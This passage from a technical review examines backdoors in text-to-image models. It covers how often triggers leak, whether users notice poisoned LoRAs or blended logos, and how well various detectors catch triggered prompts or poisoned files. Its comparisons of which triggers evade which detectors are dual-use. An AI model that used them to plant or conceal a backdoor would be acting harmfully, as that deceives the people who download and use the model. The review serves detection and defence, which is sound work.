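| Rare and unreliable trigger, no leakage | 0.002 | 0.5 | 0 | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| Rare and unreliable trigger, some leakage | 0.002 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 10% | 67% | over 99% |
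| Secret key that users never type, some leakage | 0 | any | 0.01 | 10% | 63% | over 99% |
| Common trigger, no leakage | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0 | 65% | over 99% | over 99% |

With the rare trigger, a leak that affects one picture in 100 raises the chance of at least one odd picture in 100 prompts from 18% to 70%. The first odd picture would come from leakage about five times out of six, so a small leak can expose a backdoor sooner than the trigger does. The two sources contribute equally when l is about f·a, which here means one odd picture in 500. A rarer trigger lowers that threshold, so the attacker has to control leakage more tightly. Once there is a leak, making the trigger less reliable hardly helps the attacker, since halving its success rate only reduces the chance from 70% to 67%.

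The formula assumes that all users type the same mix of prompts, but leakage tends to affect words related to the trigger. If half of all car pictures looked wrong and 2% of prompts asked for cars, the average leakage rate would again be 1%. Someone who generates only landscapes would never see a wrong car, while someone who mostly asks for cars would see one almost immediately. Fewer than 70% of users would see a wrong picture within 100 prompts, but those who did would often see several.

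### How often poisoned LoRAs misfire

Chen and colleagues measured an "error trigger rate" for their poisoned LoRAs, which is the false trigger rate minus the rate at which the original LoRA shows the same content. They tested four kinds of target on five LoRAs each, using ordinary picture captions as prompts. The error trigger rate averaged 0.8% over the 20 combinations, and 1.9% when the prompt also contained the word that activates the LoRA's advertised style.

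They describe these rates as nearly zero. But people who download a LoRA normally type that word, and a 1.9% rate gives an 85% chance of at least one false trigger in 100 pictures.

The individual rates are also imprecise. They are all multiples of 2%, which suggests that each comes from only 50 pictures or captions. If a backdoor leaks into 1% of pictures, a sample of 50 will contain no affected pictures about 61% of the time, so a measured rate of 0% does not rule out a leak that matters to users.

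Chen and colleagues also tested poisoned LoRAs on Civitai, a site that hosts LoRAs and generates pictures with them, making 100 pictures per setting. One LoRA added a Nike logo when the prompt contained "sportswear". Its error trigger rate was 7% on the base model used to train it and 0% on three others. The rate also varied from 8% to 24% depending on the sampler, the procedure that removes the noise step by step. Users choose both the base model and the sampler, so an attacker cannot know a LoRA's error trigger rate in advance. Another LoRA, which stamped a web address on the picture when the prompt contained "sexy", had a rate of 0% in all these tests.

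### How ordinary mistakes hide a leak

In tests by Huang and colleagues, even the unaltered model failed on 6% of fridges and 4% of cans. A leak of 1% is small compared with those rates, though some of the failures may be CLIP's mistakes.

A tester could compare the suspect model with an unaltered one and count the failures of each. If the unaltered model fails at rate p₀ and the suspect one at rate p₁, the number of pictures needed from each model is roughly

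n = 7.85 · [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

The constant 7.85 is for a test that detects a real difference 80% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time. For an unaltered model that fails in 5% of pictures, the formula gives these numbers:

| Failure rate of the suspect model | Pictures needed from each model |
|---|---|
| 6% | about 8,200 |
| 7% | about 2,200 |
| 10% | about 430 |
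| 25% | about 46 |

Few users would make thousands of pictures to check a downloaded model. Even the normal error rate is hard to estimate from a hundred pictures. If 6 of 100 fridges go unrecognized, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 12%. A handful of pictures would be enough only if the damage were as severe as in the poisoned DreamBooth models.

A user who can recognize the backdoor's target needs hundreds of pictures to notice it, rather than the thousands needed when every failure is counted alike. An unaltered model asked for a fridge might draw a cupboard, but it would hardly ever draw one particular Chow Chow. Assuming it never would, a user whose model leaks that dog into 1% of pictures has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once in 299 pictures, and the same chance of seeing it at least twice in 473.

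A leak is harder to notice when it resembles the errors people are used to. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026) found that the best models it tested, Gemini 3 Pro Image and FLUX.2, lost points mainly by drawing the wrong number of objects. Gemini also produced garbled text, distorted shapes and details that the prompt had not mentioned. *ImagenWorld* (2026), an evaluation by human judges, lists distorted people and skipped instructions among the recurring mistakes. A user could easily take a warped door or an extra object for one of these ordinary errors, but not a dog in place of a car.

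A logo added by a backdoor is especially easy to mistake for normal output. *What's Pulling the Strings?* (2025) found that nearly all the image models it tested put Apple logos on some laptops without being asked, though DALL-E 3 never did. Among the open models, the more realistic ones tended to draw more brand logos. Chen and colleagues found Nike logos in 13.8% of 500 "sportswear" pictures from a base model with no LoRA loaded.

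### From one odd picture to a pattern

A user who asks for a beautiful car and gets a dog will probably try the same prompt again. If the trigger works 99% of the time, the next three pictures will all show dogs in 97% of cases, and the user will soon connect the dog with the prompt. If it works 30% of the time, the next three will all show dogs in fewer than 3% of cases, and the user may dismiss the first dog as a fluke. A lower success rate therefore makes the trigger harder to identify, even where leakage means that the first odd picture appears almost as early.

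Leakage is harder to trace to a word because it can appear in prompts that have little in common. The user has to recognize that the pictures share something, such as the same dog or symbol. But leakage also gives the user more odd pictures to compare. In the invented example with the rare trigger, the chance of getting at least two odd pictures in 100 prompts is 2% without leakage and 34% with a 1% leakage rate.

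Repetition can also turn a harmless-looking logo into evidence. One of the LoRAs that Chen and colleagues tested drew a Nike logo in 11% of "sportswear" pictures before they poisoned it and in 92% afterwards. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one in 1,000 such LoRAs carries this backdoor. The probability that a given LoRA is poisoned then rises as follows:

| "Sportswear" pictures in a row with a Nike logo | Probability that the LoRA is poisoned |
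|---|---|
| 1 | under 1% |
| 2 | 7% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 4 | 83% |

This calculation assumes that every clean LoRA draws the logo 11% of the time. A clean LoRA trained on photographs of people in Nike clothes might draw it as often as the poisoned one. A user could then correctly notice that the logo appears unusually often but wrongly conclude that someone had tampered with the file.

The person who trained the model may not know the cause either. In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) blended logos into the pictures of a training set that other people might download. Models trained on such sets drew the logo without any trigger. When a quarter of the training pictures contained the logo, it appeared in 10.5% of generated pictures, so a user who generates ten pictures has a 67% chance of seeing it at least once. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o struggled to spot the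 edited training pictures one at a time but could pick out the repeated logo when shown several together. They give examples of this but no detection rate.

### What people noticed in experiments

Jang and colleagues also tested whether people could spot the edited training pictures. Each participant saw 25 pictures with a blended logo and 25 originals, shown one at a time in mixed order. The researchers asked participants to imagine they were choosing pictures to train a model and warned them that some had been manipulated, according to the appendix to *Silent Branding Attack*. Participants could accept each picture or reject it for a stated reason, such as poor quality or signs of manipulation.

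Participants flagged fewer than 2% of the pictures with blended logos as manipulated, about as rarely as they flagged the originals. They caught far more of the logos that the researchers had simply pasted on. The warning should have made participants more alert than ordinary users, so the low rate for blended logos is good evidence that a well-blended logo is hard to notice in a single picture.

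People did much better when they knew what to look for. In another test, Jang and colleagues showed participants the logo and asked whether it appeared in pictures from the poisoned model. They said it did in 85% of cases. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of knowing the logo, because the instructions said that every picture contained a hidden logo, and the test included only pictures in which software had already detected it. Still, a user who has identified a logo once will probably find it more easily in later pictures.

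The user study by Chen and colleagues tested only how closely a poisoned LoRA matched the original's style when the prompt did not contain the trigger. It collected 1,200 ratings of picture pairs, with one picture from the original LoRA and one from the poisoned version. Both pictures came from the same prompt, which combined the LoRA's usual style word with "a man playing soccer". Participants rated how similar the styles were from 0 to 10 and were told to ignore the content.

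Two different pictures from the same unpoisoned LoRA scored 8.13 on average. Mean scores for ten poisoned LoRAs ranged from 7.23 to 8.97, so poisoning had little effect on the style. But participants were supposed to ignore any unexpected logo they saw. The study therefore shows that the LoRAs still worked as advertised, but provides little evidence about whether people would notice the backdoor.

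Chen and colleagues also asked people which of two pictures had better texture, lighting and overall appeal, without revealing which came from a poisoned LoRA. They preferred the poisoned LoRAs' pictures in 40% to 60% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no preference. Poor picture quality is therefore unlikely to put users off, but again the participants were not looking for a backdoor.

Other researchers did ask people directly about tampering. *Implicit Bias Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes an attack that makes pictures subtly gloomier or more cheerful whatever the prompt says. The researchers showed 24 people 20 pairs of pictures each, an original beside an altered version. When asked which picture was more likely to contain an implanted bias, participants chose the altered one 35.8% of the time and the original 35.7%, and were unsure the rest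 of the time.

When asked which picture looked more negative, however, participants chose the gloomier altered picture 67.3% of the time and the original only 8.9%. They could see the effect without taking it as a sign of tampering. Ordinary users would find tampering even harder to spot, since they have no original picture for comparison.

*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) reports that people also failed to spot hidden patterns in pictures used to train image classifiers. Twenty people learned what such patterns typically look like, then tried to pick the one poisoned picture out of five, and did no better than guessing. These patterns are meant to be invisible, though, whereas an image generator's backdoor usually has to put something visible in the picture to be useful.

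None of these experiments recorded when people using a backdoored image model for their own purposes became suspicious, and none tested whether people notice cars textured like cans.

Research on other software suggests that users often find an innocent explanation for odd behavior. In *Hacking in the Blind* (2016), a study of covert attacks on user interfaces, 987 people completed a task while the researchers secretly manipulated the program. One participant reported a "possible bug" in the sliders. The researchers concluded that people are used to errors in software. This would also make a strange picture less alarming.

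The closest test of normal use involved text rather than images. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had 179 people use a chatbot whose answers contained no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements, or labelled advertisements. Participants generally noticed the products but did not necessarily think of them as advertisements. Even with the label, 49% noticed no advertisements. They also rated the answers with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than those without advertisements.

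A user could likewise see a logo in a generated picture without questioning it. But participants used the chatbot for no more than 30 minutes, which is too short to show what happens with a rare trigger. At the hypothetical rates above, a user would need about 350 prompts for a 50% chance of seeing the target at least once if nothing leaked, and about 58 if the leakage rate were 1%.

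## Can software flag a prompt that carries a trigger?

A user may need hundreds of pictures to notice a backdoor, but an input-level detector can check every prompt as it arrives. When Liu and Zhang compared several detectors against personalization backdoors in September 2026, two flagged every prompt that contained the trigger, while the others missed more than 60%.

The detectors differ mainly in which sign of a trigger they measure. Most need the model's weights and examine numbers inside the network. Two need only the finished pictures, so they also work when a company runs the model on its own servers without releasing the weights.

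### Uniform attention

T2IShield, an early attempt at detection from 2024, examines attention maps, which show how strongly each word influences each region of the picture. In a normal picture of a dog under an umbrella, the maps for "dog" and "umbrella" look different. Some triggers control the whole picture, which makes the maps for all the words look much the same. T2IShield flags prompts whose maps are unusually similar to one another.

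Xu, Zhong and colleagues explain in *Fine-grained Prompt Screening* why this rarely works for personalization. If a backdoor replaces only the car, the other words still control the rest of the picture, and their maps stay normal. In their tests, T2IShield caught 95% of prompts with a Rickrolling trigger but only 15% of those with a personalization trigger.

### Removing one word at a time

*Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced NaviT2I, which looks for a word that affects the network more than its meaning would justify. It removes each word in turn and measures the change in the network's activations, which are the numbers its layers produce.

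Suppose a backdoor makes a model draw a Chow Chow for "[V] car", and a user types "a [V] car and a bicycle on a wet road". NaviT2I checks this prompt as follows.

1. It skips "a", "and" and "on", because such words are too common to serve as triggers.
2. It makes five altered prompts, each with one of the remaining words replaced by a blank token. (This example treats "[V]" as a single token.)
3. It runs the first denoising step for the original prompt and for each altered one, always from the same noise, and adds up the changes in activations over the layers.
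4. It divides each total by the change in the text encoder's output, which stands for the change in meaning.
5. It compares the largest ratio with the typical one:

score = largest ratio ÷ average of the ratios below the 75th percentile

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Word removed | Change in activations | Change in meaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "[V]" | 12 | 2 | 6.0 |
| "car" | 12 | 4 | 3.0 |
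| "bicycle" | 6 | 5 | 1.2 |
| "road" | 4 | 4 | 1.0 |
| "wet" | 2.4 | 3 | 0.8 |

The 75th percentile is 3.0, so the average covers only "bicycle", "road" and "wet". That average is 1.0, and the score is 6.0. Removing either "[V]" or "car" breaks the trigger, so both words have high ratios, but "[V]" stands out more because it has little meaning of its own.

NaviT2I sets its threshold 1.2 standard deviations above the average score of harmless prompts. If harmless prompts averaged 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the threshold would be 2.6 and the software would flag this prompt. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 11.5% of harmless prompts will also exceed a threshold set this way. Liu and Zhang measured a similar average false positive rate for NaviT2I, 10.3% over 15 backdoor settings.

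One denoising step is enough because the early steps largely determine what the picture will show. Zhai and colleagues switched between a triggered and a harmless prompt partway through generating a picture, and the result followed the earlier prompt even when the later one was used for more steps. The check therefore needs about seven runs of the network for a typical caption, compared with 50 to generate a whole picture.

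### Other traces inside the model

**Word-by-word screening.** Xu and colleagues' detector, GrainPS, pairs each word of the prompt with each noun that names an object, then compares the pair's cross-attention keys and values with those of the noun alone. In an unaltered model, "beautiful cat" and "cat" produce similar keys and values, but a backdoor triggered by "beautiful cat" makes them less similar.

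Some harmless words also change a noun a great deal. A motorcycle store is quite unlike a store in general. GrainPS therefore subtracts the similarity that BERT, an ordinary language model, finds between the same two phrases:

alignment = similarity in the image model − similarity in BERT

With invented numbers, "motorcycle store" might score 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and a triggered "beautiful cat" might score 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6. Only the second score is below the threshold of −0.29. The software marks a prompt as suspicious if one of its words produces enough scores below the threshold, and such a score counts double if the word is next to the noun.

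**Scaled attention.** SET disturbs the network on purpose. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, multiply the attention scores S by a factor λ before the network converts them into shares:

output = softmax(λ · S) · V

Softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and V contains the tokens' values. If two tokens score 1 and 0, their shares are normally 73% and 27%. With λ = 0.2 the shares become 55% and 45%, and with λ = 7 the first token gets 99.9%. SET uses five values of λ between 0.2 and 20 and records how much each one changes the output in several layers during the first five denoising steps. It uses 1,000 harmless prompts to establish the normal range of these changes, and flags any prompt whose changes fall outside that range.

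**Departure from normal denoising.** Li and colleagues developed NDDL, short for Normal Diffusion Dynamics Learning, which they described in September 2026. At each step it summarizes the attention, the unfinished picture and the predicted noise in a list of d numbers, r_t. A small network, trained only on harmless prompts, predicts the next list from the current one. The error at each step is

error = ‖actual r_{t+1} − predicted r_{t+1}‖² ÷ d

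NDDL averages this error over short runs of steps and uses the highest average as the prompt's score. In a test with BadT2I, each of the three parts of the summary alone gave an AUC of 59% to 63%, barely better than guessing, while the three together gave 99.2%. The middle of the denoising process was the most informative, so NDDL has to run much more of that process than NaviT2I does.

**Comparison with the clean model.** Liu and Zhang adapted TokenScanner, their scanner for model files, to check single prompts. For each token with embedding h, it calculates how much the suspect file changes the token's key and value:

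token score = ‖ΔW_K · h‖ × ‖ΔW_V · h‖

The software takes each token's median score over the layers and gives the prompt the score of its highest-scoring token. If the file also alters the text encoder, the software measures the shift in the token's embedding too. The calculation takes about a thousandth of a second. Unlike the other detectors, the software needs a clean copy of the base model, but LoRA users normally have one.

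### Judging by the pictures alone

*UFID*, by Guan, Hu and colleagues, adds unrelated phrases such as "Iron Man" to the prompt, generates a picture from each version, and measures how similar the pictures are. The pictures should vary if the prompt is harmless, but should be nearly the same if it triggers a backdoor with one fixed target.

UFID adds phrases to a prompt and flags it if the resulting images stay too similar. This works for VillanDiffusion, where Zhai and colleagues measured an AUC of 95.7% for one trigger and 99.9% for another. On a personalization backdoor, UFID's AUC was only 64.0%, because the model draws the same dog each time but the added phrases still change everything around it.

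BlackMirror instead looks for one detail that is wrong in the same way every time. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BlackMirror*, combine a language model, which reads the prompt, with a vision-language model, which describes pictures. For the prompt with "[V] car", the steps would be these:

1. The language model lists the objects in the prompt: car, bicycle, road.
2. The image model draws a picture, and the vision-language model lists its contents several times. BlackMirror keeps the objects that appear in at least half of the lists, here a dog, a bicycle, a road and a tree.
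3. The bicycle and the road match the prompt. The dog and the tree are unexpected, and the car is missing.
4. BlackMirror removes matching objects at random, which gives prompts such as "a [V] car on a wet road", and generates five new pictures.
5. For each picture, the vision-language model estimates the probability that it contains a dog, a tree or a car.
6. BlackMirror averages these estimates and flags the prompt if any unexpected object is present, or any missing one absent, with an average probability above 0.999.

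The tree will probably disappear from some of the new pictures, but the dog will stay. Without this second check, BlackMirror wrongly flagged 93% of harmless prompts on average, compared with 15% with it.

The high threshold suits triggers that almost always work. If a trigger works 85% of the time, all five new pictures will show the dog in only 44% of cases, and a single picture of a car pulls the average well below 0.999. BlackMirror would therefore find an unreliable trigger harder to confirm, just as a user who retries a prompt does.

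### Results for the personalization backdoor

Liu and Zhang tested each detector on 500 prompts with the trigger and 500 without it. The backdoor was in a full copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They cite Huang and colleagues for the attack but do not say whether they used Textual Inversion or DreamBooth.

| Detector | Triggered prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TokenScanner, input-level version | 100% | 4.2% | 100% |
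| NaviT2I | 100% | 10.6% | 99.98% |
| GrainPS | 37.8% | 9.8% | not reported |
| SET | 32.6% | 8.4% | 74.6% |

Liu and Zhang developed the detector that performed best, but the result for NaviT2I has independent support. Zhai and colleagues had earlier measured an AUC of 99.8% for NaviT2I when the trigger "* car" produced a Chow Chow, though they kept only prompts in which the trigger worked.

NaviT2I's false alarms come mostly from its threshold. Its AUC of 99.98% implies that a threshold that flagged only 1% of harmless prompts would still have caught at least 98% of triggered ones.

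False alarms matter more in practice than in this test, where half the prompts contained the trigger. If only one prompt in 1,000 contained it, then at the measured rates NaviT2I would raise about 106 false alarms for every real trigger, and TokenScanner about 42. Users would soon learn to ignore the warnings. A service that blocked every flagged prompt would turn away about one harmless request in 9 with NaviT2I, or one in 24 with TokenScanner.

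GrainPS did much better in its developers' own tests, where it caught 86.9% of prompts with personalization triggers. The precision that Xu and colleagues report implies a false positive rate of about 9%, close to the 9.8% in the later comparison, so a looser threshold doesn't explain the better result. Xu and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and averaged over six backdoored models with different triggers and targets, so the difference may come from the models or the triggers. *BlackMirror* lists almost the same figures for GrainPS, probably copied from Xu and colleagues rather than measured again.

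*Scaling Exposes the Trigger* tests SET only on backdoors that don't use personalization, but its results suggest why SET might do badly when others use it. SET's average AUC was 95.1% with 1,000 harmless training prompts, but 61.8% with 800 and 44.5% with 1,200. SET depends so heavily on this setting that it may have been tuned to the backdoors in the paper's own tests.

BlackMirror caught 95.65% of prompts with a personalization trigger and raised no false alarms, but the test may have been smaller than reported. *BlackMirror* describes 100 triggered and 100 harmless prompts per backdoor, yet no whole number out of 100 gives 95.65%. That figure matches 22 out of 23, and UFID's 73.91% in the same test matches 17 out of 23. If the test used about 50 prompts, half of them harmless, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 10%.

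### How detection varies with the trigger

Liu and Zhang's comparison also covers triggers that look more natural. The table shows the share of triggered prompts that each detector flagged. Liu and Zhang name the attacks but not the exact triggers, so the first column gives the kind of trigger each attack normally uses.

| Usual trigger | NaviT2I | SET | GrainPS | TokenScanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
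| Look-alike letter, new content (Rickrolling) | 100% | 94.4% | 58.2% | 100% |
| Look-alike letter, new style (Rickrolling) | 97.8% | 62.4% | 45.2% | 100% |
| Invisible character (BadT2I) | 68.8% | 100% | 15.8% | 100% |
| "I like this photo." (BadT2I) | 69.0% | 15.6% | 38.4% | 100% |
| "beautiful cat" (EvilEdit) | 32.2% | 34.2% | 20.2% | 99.6% |
| Adjective and noun in a LoRA | 52.4% | 17.8% | 12.4% | 69.0% |
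| Sentence structure (IBA) | 37.8% | 65.8% | 19.4% | 100% |
| Whole scene | 27.6% | 18.2% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Common keyword in a LoRA | 4.2% | 33.6% | 35.0% | 100% |

NaviT2I and SET flagged nearly every prompt with a look-alike letter that changed the picture's content, but only about a third of prompts with "beautiful cat". NaviT2I may miss these partly because its ratio weighs a word's effect on the network against how much removing the word changes the prompt's meaning. Removing "beautiful" changes the meaning, so even a large effect looks less suspicious than the same effect from a meaningless string.

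The personalization trigger in Zhai and colleagues' test, "* car", contains an odd character. None of these studies reports results for a personalization backdoor triggered by an ordinary phrase such as "beautiful car", so NaviT2I's near-perfect scores may not hold for that kind of trigger.

The target also affects detection. The two Rickrolling attacks use the same kind of trigger, yet SET caught 94.4% of the prompts when the trigger replaced the content and 62.4% when it changed the style. The low detection rates for "beautiful cat" may be partly due to its target, which replaces one animal and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged.

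Zhai and colleagues came closer to isolating the trigger's effect by giving BadT2I the same target with two different triggers. NaviT2I's AUC was 97.0% for an invisible character and 89.7% for the sentence "I like this photo." The sentence was harder to detect, but it also had a higher false trigger rate, at 7.0% compared with zero. Liu and Zhang did not find the same difference in detection. NaviT2I scored 90.1% for BadT2I's usual trigger and 91.0% for the sentence, while SET flagged 100% of prompts with the usual trigger and 15.6% of those with the sentence.

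**Sentence structure.** IBA was designed to leave few traces inside the model. In *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, NaviT2I's AUC fell to 54.9% on this attack, while SET scored 92.9%. Liu and Zhang found a smaller but still clear gap, with 75.2% for NaviT2I and 88.3% for SET.

One version of T2IShield scored only 5.5% on IBA, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because it flagged unusually uniform attention maps and triggered prompts nearly always had less uniform maps than harmless ones. A rule that flagged unusually varied maps would have scored 94.5%. An inspector cannot know the direction in advance, so methods that flag departures in any direction, such as SET, have an advantage. SET's score separated triggered prompts from harmless ones well, but its cut-off was in the wrong place, so it classified only 64.9% of the prompts correctly.

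Some hidden patterns don't make usable triggers. Zhai and colleagues tried to train a backdoor to respond to prompts written in the style of the Bible, but it activated on 28.5% of such prompts and on 16.3% of ordinary ones.

NaviT2I flagged 4.2% of prompts containing a common keyword that triggered a poisoned LoRA, compared with 7.6% of harmless prompts in the same test. It therefore missed nearly all uses of the kind of trigger that ordinary users are most likely to set off.

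TokenScanner caught all of them. It performed worst on the LoRAs that use an adjective and a noun, whose harmless identifiers also produce a strong response. Liu and Zhang included those identifiers in the prompts they used to set the threshold, so a trigger had to stand out from them.

A warning is more useful if it names the suspicious word, because users can then rephrase the prompt and check whether the same word sets off the backdoor elsewhere. To find the word, Li and colleagues replaced each word in the prompt with a neutral one such as "the" and checked how far NDDL's score fell. They counted a success only if the software identified every token of the trigger. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it did so in 98.8% of prompts with a one-token trigger, 98.5% with several tokens, 96.0% with a special character and 89.2% with a sentence.

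### Why do studies disagree about "beautiful cat"?

Four studies measured how well NaviT2I detects EvilEdit, with AUCs from 70.8% to 95.5%. Three also tested at least one older detector. COCO contains photographs with short captions, and DiffusionDB contains prompts that people typed. Where a study tested two versions of T2IShield, the table gives the better result.

| Study | Model | Test prompts | NaviT2I | T2IShield | UFID |
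|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues | SD 1.4 | COCO captions about cats, only where the trigger worked | 85.5% | 57.8% | 42.7% |
| *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* | SD 1.4 | COCO captions, with the trigger added to those about cats | 70.8% | 45.0% | 49.0% |
| Liu and Zhang | SD 1.4 | COCO captions | 73.4% | not tested | not tested |
| Li and colleagues | SD 1.5 | DiffusionDB prompts | 95.5% | 85.8% | 62.2% |

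All three detectors did best in the study by Li and colleagues, which suggests that the backdoor was easier to detect there. An unusually good set-up of NaviT2I would not explain the other two detectors' results. Different thresholds should not affect these figures either, because the AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds.

The choice of prompts probably explains part of the range. A trigger that fails to change the picture may also be harder to detect, and EvilEdit often failed in Lin and colleagues' benchmark. Zhai and colleagues removed prompts whose triggers had failed before they tested detection, which may be why their result of 85.5% is higher than the other two for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

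DiffusionDB prompts differ from captions in length and style. Few are about cats, so detection may depend heavily on how Li and colleagues inserted "beautiful cat". Adding a cat to an unrelated prompt would stand out more than adding an adjective to a caption that already mentions a cat. But not every backdoor was easier to find in DiffusionDB prompts. For Rickrolling, NaviT2I scored 89.1% in the same study, compared with 99% or more in the other three.

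The version of Stable Diffusion is a weaker explanation. *BlackMirror* also used version 1.5, with prompts that a language model wrote in the style of photo captions. In that test, NaviT2I caught 62% of the "beautiful cat" prompts and flagged 18% of harmless ones. These results are much closer to those for version 1.4 than to the 95.5%.

Li and colleagues may also have calculated the AUC differently. In their results for version 1.5, the AUC and the accuracy are never more than 1.1 points apart, for any detector or attack. The gap is often larger in other papers. Zhai and colleagues, for example, reported an AUC of 85.5% and an accuracy of 71.7%. When both groups of prompts are the same size, an AUC calculated from yes-or-no decisions instead of scores equals the accuracy, so Li and colleagues may have used something close to that. If they did, their AUCs would depend on the detectors' thresholds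 after all, and would not be comparable with the others.

For captions, an AUC of 70% to 85% is the better-supported estimate of how well NaviT2I detects the trigger "beautiful cat". The 95.5% figure may hold for prompts like those in DiffusionDB, but no second study has tested that.

### Do detectors work on newer image models?

Stable Diffusion 3.5 and PixArt-α replace the U-Net with a transformer, which processes the picture as a sequence of patches. Detectors that depend on particular parts of the U-Net may need changes to work on these models. Zhai and colleagues could not apply T2IShield to Stable Diffusion 3.5 for this reason.

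NDDL still worked on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and PixArt-α, with AUCs of 92.7% and 91.7%, but it was less accurate than on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where its AUC was at least 97% for every attack. NaviT2I scored 82.5% and 87.0% in the same tests. In Zhai and colleagues' own tests on Stable Diffusion 3.5, NaviT2I scored 99.9% when the trigger replaced the picture's content and 82.8% when it changed the style, so accuracy again depended on the attack's target. UFID did no better than guessing in either study.

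The tests on Stable Diffusion 3.5 used only Rickrolling, which alters the text encoder. The trigger changes the prompt's embeddings before they reach the transformer, so these results provide little evidence about backdoors in the transformer's own weights, where DreamBooth or a typical LoRA would put them.

Li and colleagues ran a broader test on SDXL, which keeps the U-Net. They used five attacks, including ones with the trigger "beautiful cat" and the LoRA trigger "cool car". NDDL's AUC ranged from 97.0% to 99.0%, and NaviT2I's from 71.6% to 96.4%. The five attacks did not include Personalization, so detection rates for it still come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5.

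## Can a trigger be found before anyone types it?

Software that checks prompts can't flag a trigger until somebody types it. But anyone who has the model file can search for the trigger before then, by checking the vocabulary for a new-token backdoor and the weights for an existing-token one.

### Comparing vocabularies

Huang and colleagues briefly considered how users could defend themselves against a new-token backdoor. They thought users without access to the model had little chance of finding the trigger, because nobody can try every possible word. Users with access could limit their tests to the added tokens, since no others can be triggers. But they doubted that users could pick out the new tokens among tens of thousands.

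A short program can easily find a trigger that was added to the model's vocabulary. Stable Diffusion's original vocabulary is public, so the program can compare it with the suspect model's and list any extra entries. For a model with the trigger "[V] car", the list would have one entry. The program should also compare the embeddings of the shared entries. Textual Inversion leaves these unchanged, so a difference would mean that someone had altered the text encoder in another way.

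Often the inspector doesn't need to make the comparison, because the file contains only the new entry. According to Hugging Face, this is the default for its Textual Inversion training program, which saves the added embeddings in a file of a few kilobytes.

An extra entry does not prove bad intent, because every honest use of Textual Inversion adds one too. The inspector must still generate a few pictures with each new entry and check that they show what the uploader advertised. One picture would usually be enough for the backdoors that Huang and colleagues made with Textual Inversion, which worked at least 99% of the time. An entry such as "beautiful car" should arouse suspicion before any pictures are generated, since an honest user has little reason to redefine two ordinary words. It looks stranger than "[V] car" in a list of added entries, although it looks more natural in a prompt.

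Comparing a model's vocabulary with the original model's cannot reveal a backdoor that uses an existing token as its trigger, because the two vocabularies will be identical. The comparison also requires a trustworthy copy of the original, which may be hard to find if the uploader does not name the base model.

The comparison is impossible when a company runs the model on its own servers and keeps the files secret. *Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that such companies give auditors the noise predictions from each generated picture instead of the weights. But the method is another form of input-level detection, so it works only if a prompt contains the trigger. Its AUC was also only 81.3% on a DreamBooth backdoor. NaviT2I scored 65.8% in the same test, so its near-perfect results on other personalization backdoors may not apply to DreamBooth.

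### How TokenScanner searches a LoRA

Liu and Zhang designed TokenScanner to find existing-token backdoors in LoRAs. It relies on the fact that training repeatedly on a word tends to make the weights respond strongly to that word. It needs the LoRA, the base model and a set of harmless LoRAs for comparison.

1. It inserts every token in the vocabulary into four short prompts, such as "a photo of …" and "a landscape containing …".
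2. It scores each token in each prompt as the single-prompt version does, by how much the LoRA changes the token's key and value, and takes the median. If the LoRA alters the text encoder, the software also measures how far each token's embedding moves.
3. It calculates how concentrated the scores are:

concentration = sum of the 5 highest scores ÷ sum of the 20 highest scores

For the text encoder, it uses the largest movement of any token instead.

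4. It ranks the result against harmless LoRAs that alter the same parts of the model. If the suspect LoRA alters both the denoising network and the text encoder, the higher of the two rankings counts.
5. It flags the LoRA if its ranking reaches the level of the top 10% of harmless ones.
6. It lists the tokens with the highest scores as candidate triggers.

The scan generates no images. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it takes about 0.4 seconds for a LoRA that changes only the denoising network and 3.4 seconds if the scan includes the text encoder, not counting the time to load the model.

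The concentration is 0.25 if the top 20 tokens all have the same score, and approaches 1 if the top five have nearly all of the total. The scores in this table are invented.

| LoRA | Five highest scores | Next 15 scores | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 5 each | 4 each | 0.29 |
| Harmless, with changes twice as large | 10 each | 8 each | 0.29 |
| Poisoned, strong response to a few tokens | 12 each | 3 each | 0.57 |
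| Poisoned, equal response to hundreds of tokens | 10 each | 10 each | 0.25 |

The second row shows why the software uses a ratio. Some LoRAs change the model more than others for harmless reasons, such as a larger training set, and the ratio cancels out this difference. The software misses the kind of backdoor in the last row, because a backdoor that affects hundreds of tokens equally looks no more concentrated than a harmless LoRA.

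### How many poisoned LoRAs did it catch?

Liu and Zhang tested the software on 840 poisoned LoRAs and 840 popular LoRAs from public sites, which they treated as harmless. It flagged 811 of the poisoned ones (96.55%) and 92 of the others (10.95%). Most of these false alarms result from the threshold, which is set to flag about one harmless LoRA in 10.

The next table shows the results by type of backdoor, with 120 LoRAs in each row. In the last two columns, finding any one token of a multi-token trigger counts as a success.

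| Trigger | LoRAs flagged | Trigger token ranked first | Trigger token in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective, in a LoRA for an object | 100% | 74.2% | 99.2% |
| Adjective, in a LoRA for a style | 100% | 82.5% | 100% |
| Common keyword | 95.8% | 82.5% | 98.3% |
| Secret key | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Words at the end of a prompt (VillanDiffusion) | 80.0% | 86.7% | 98.3% |
| Look-alike letter, new content | 100% | 100% | 100% |
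| Look-alike letter, new style | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All 840 | 96.55% | 89.4% | 99.4% |

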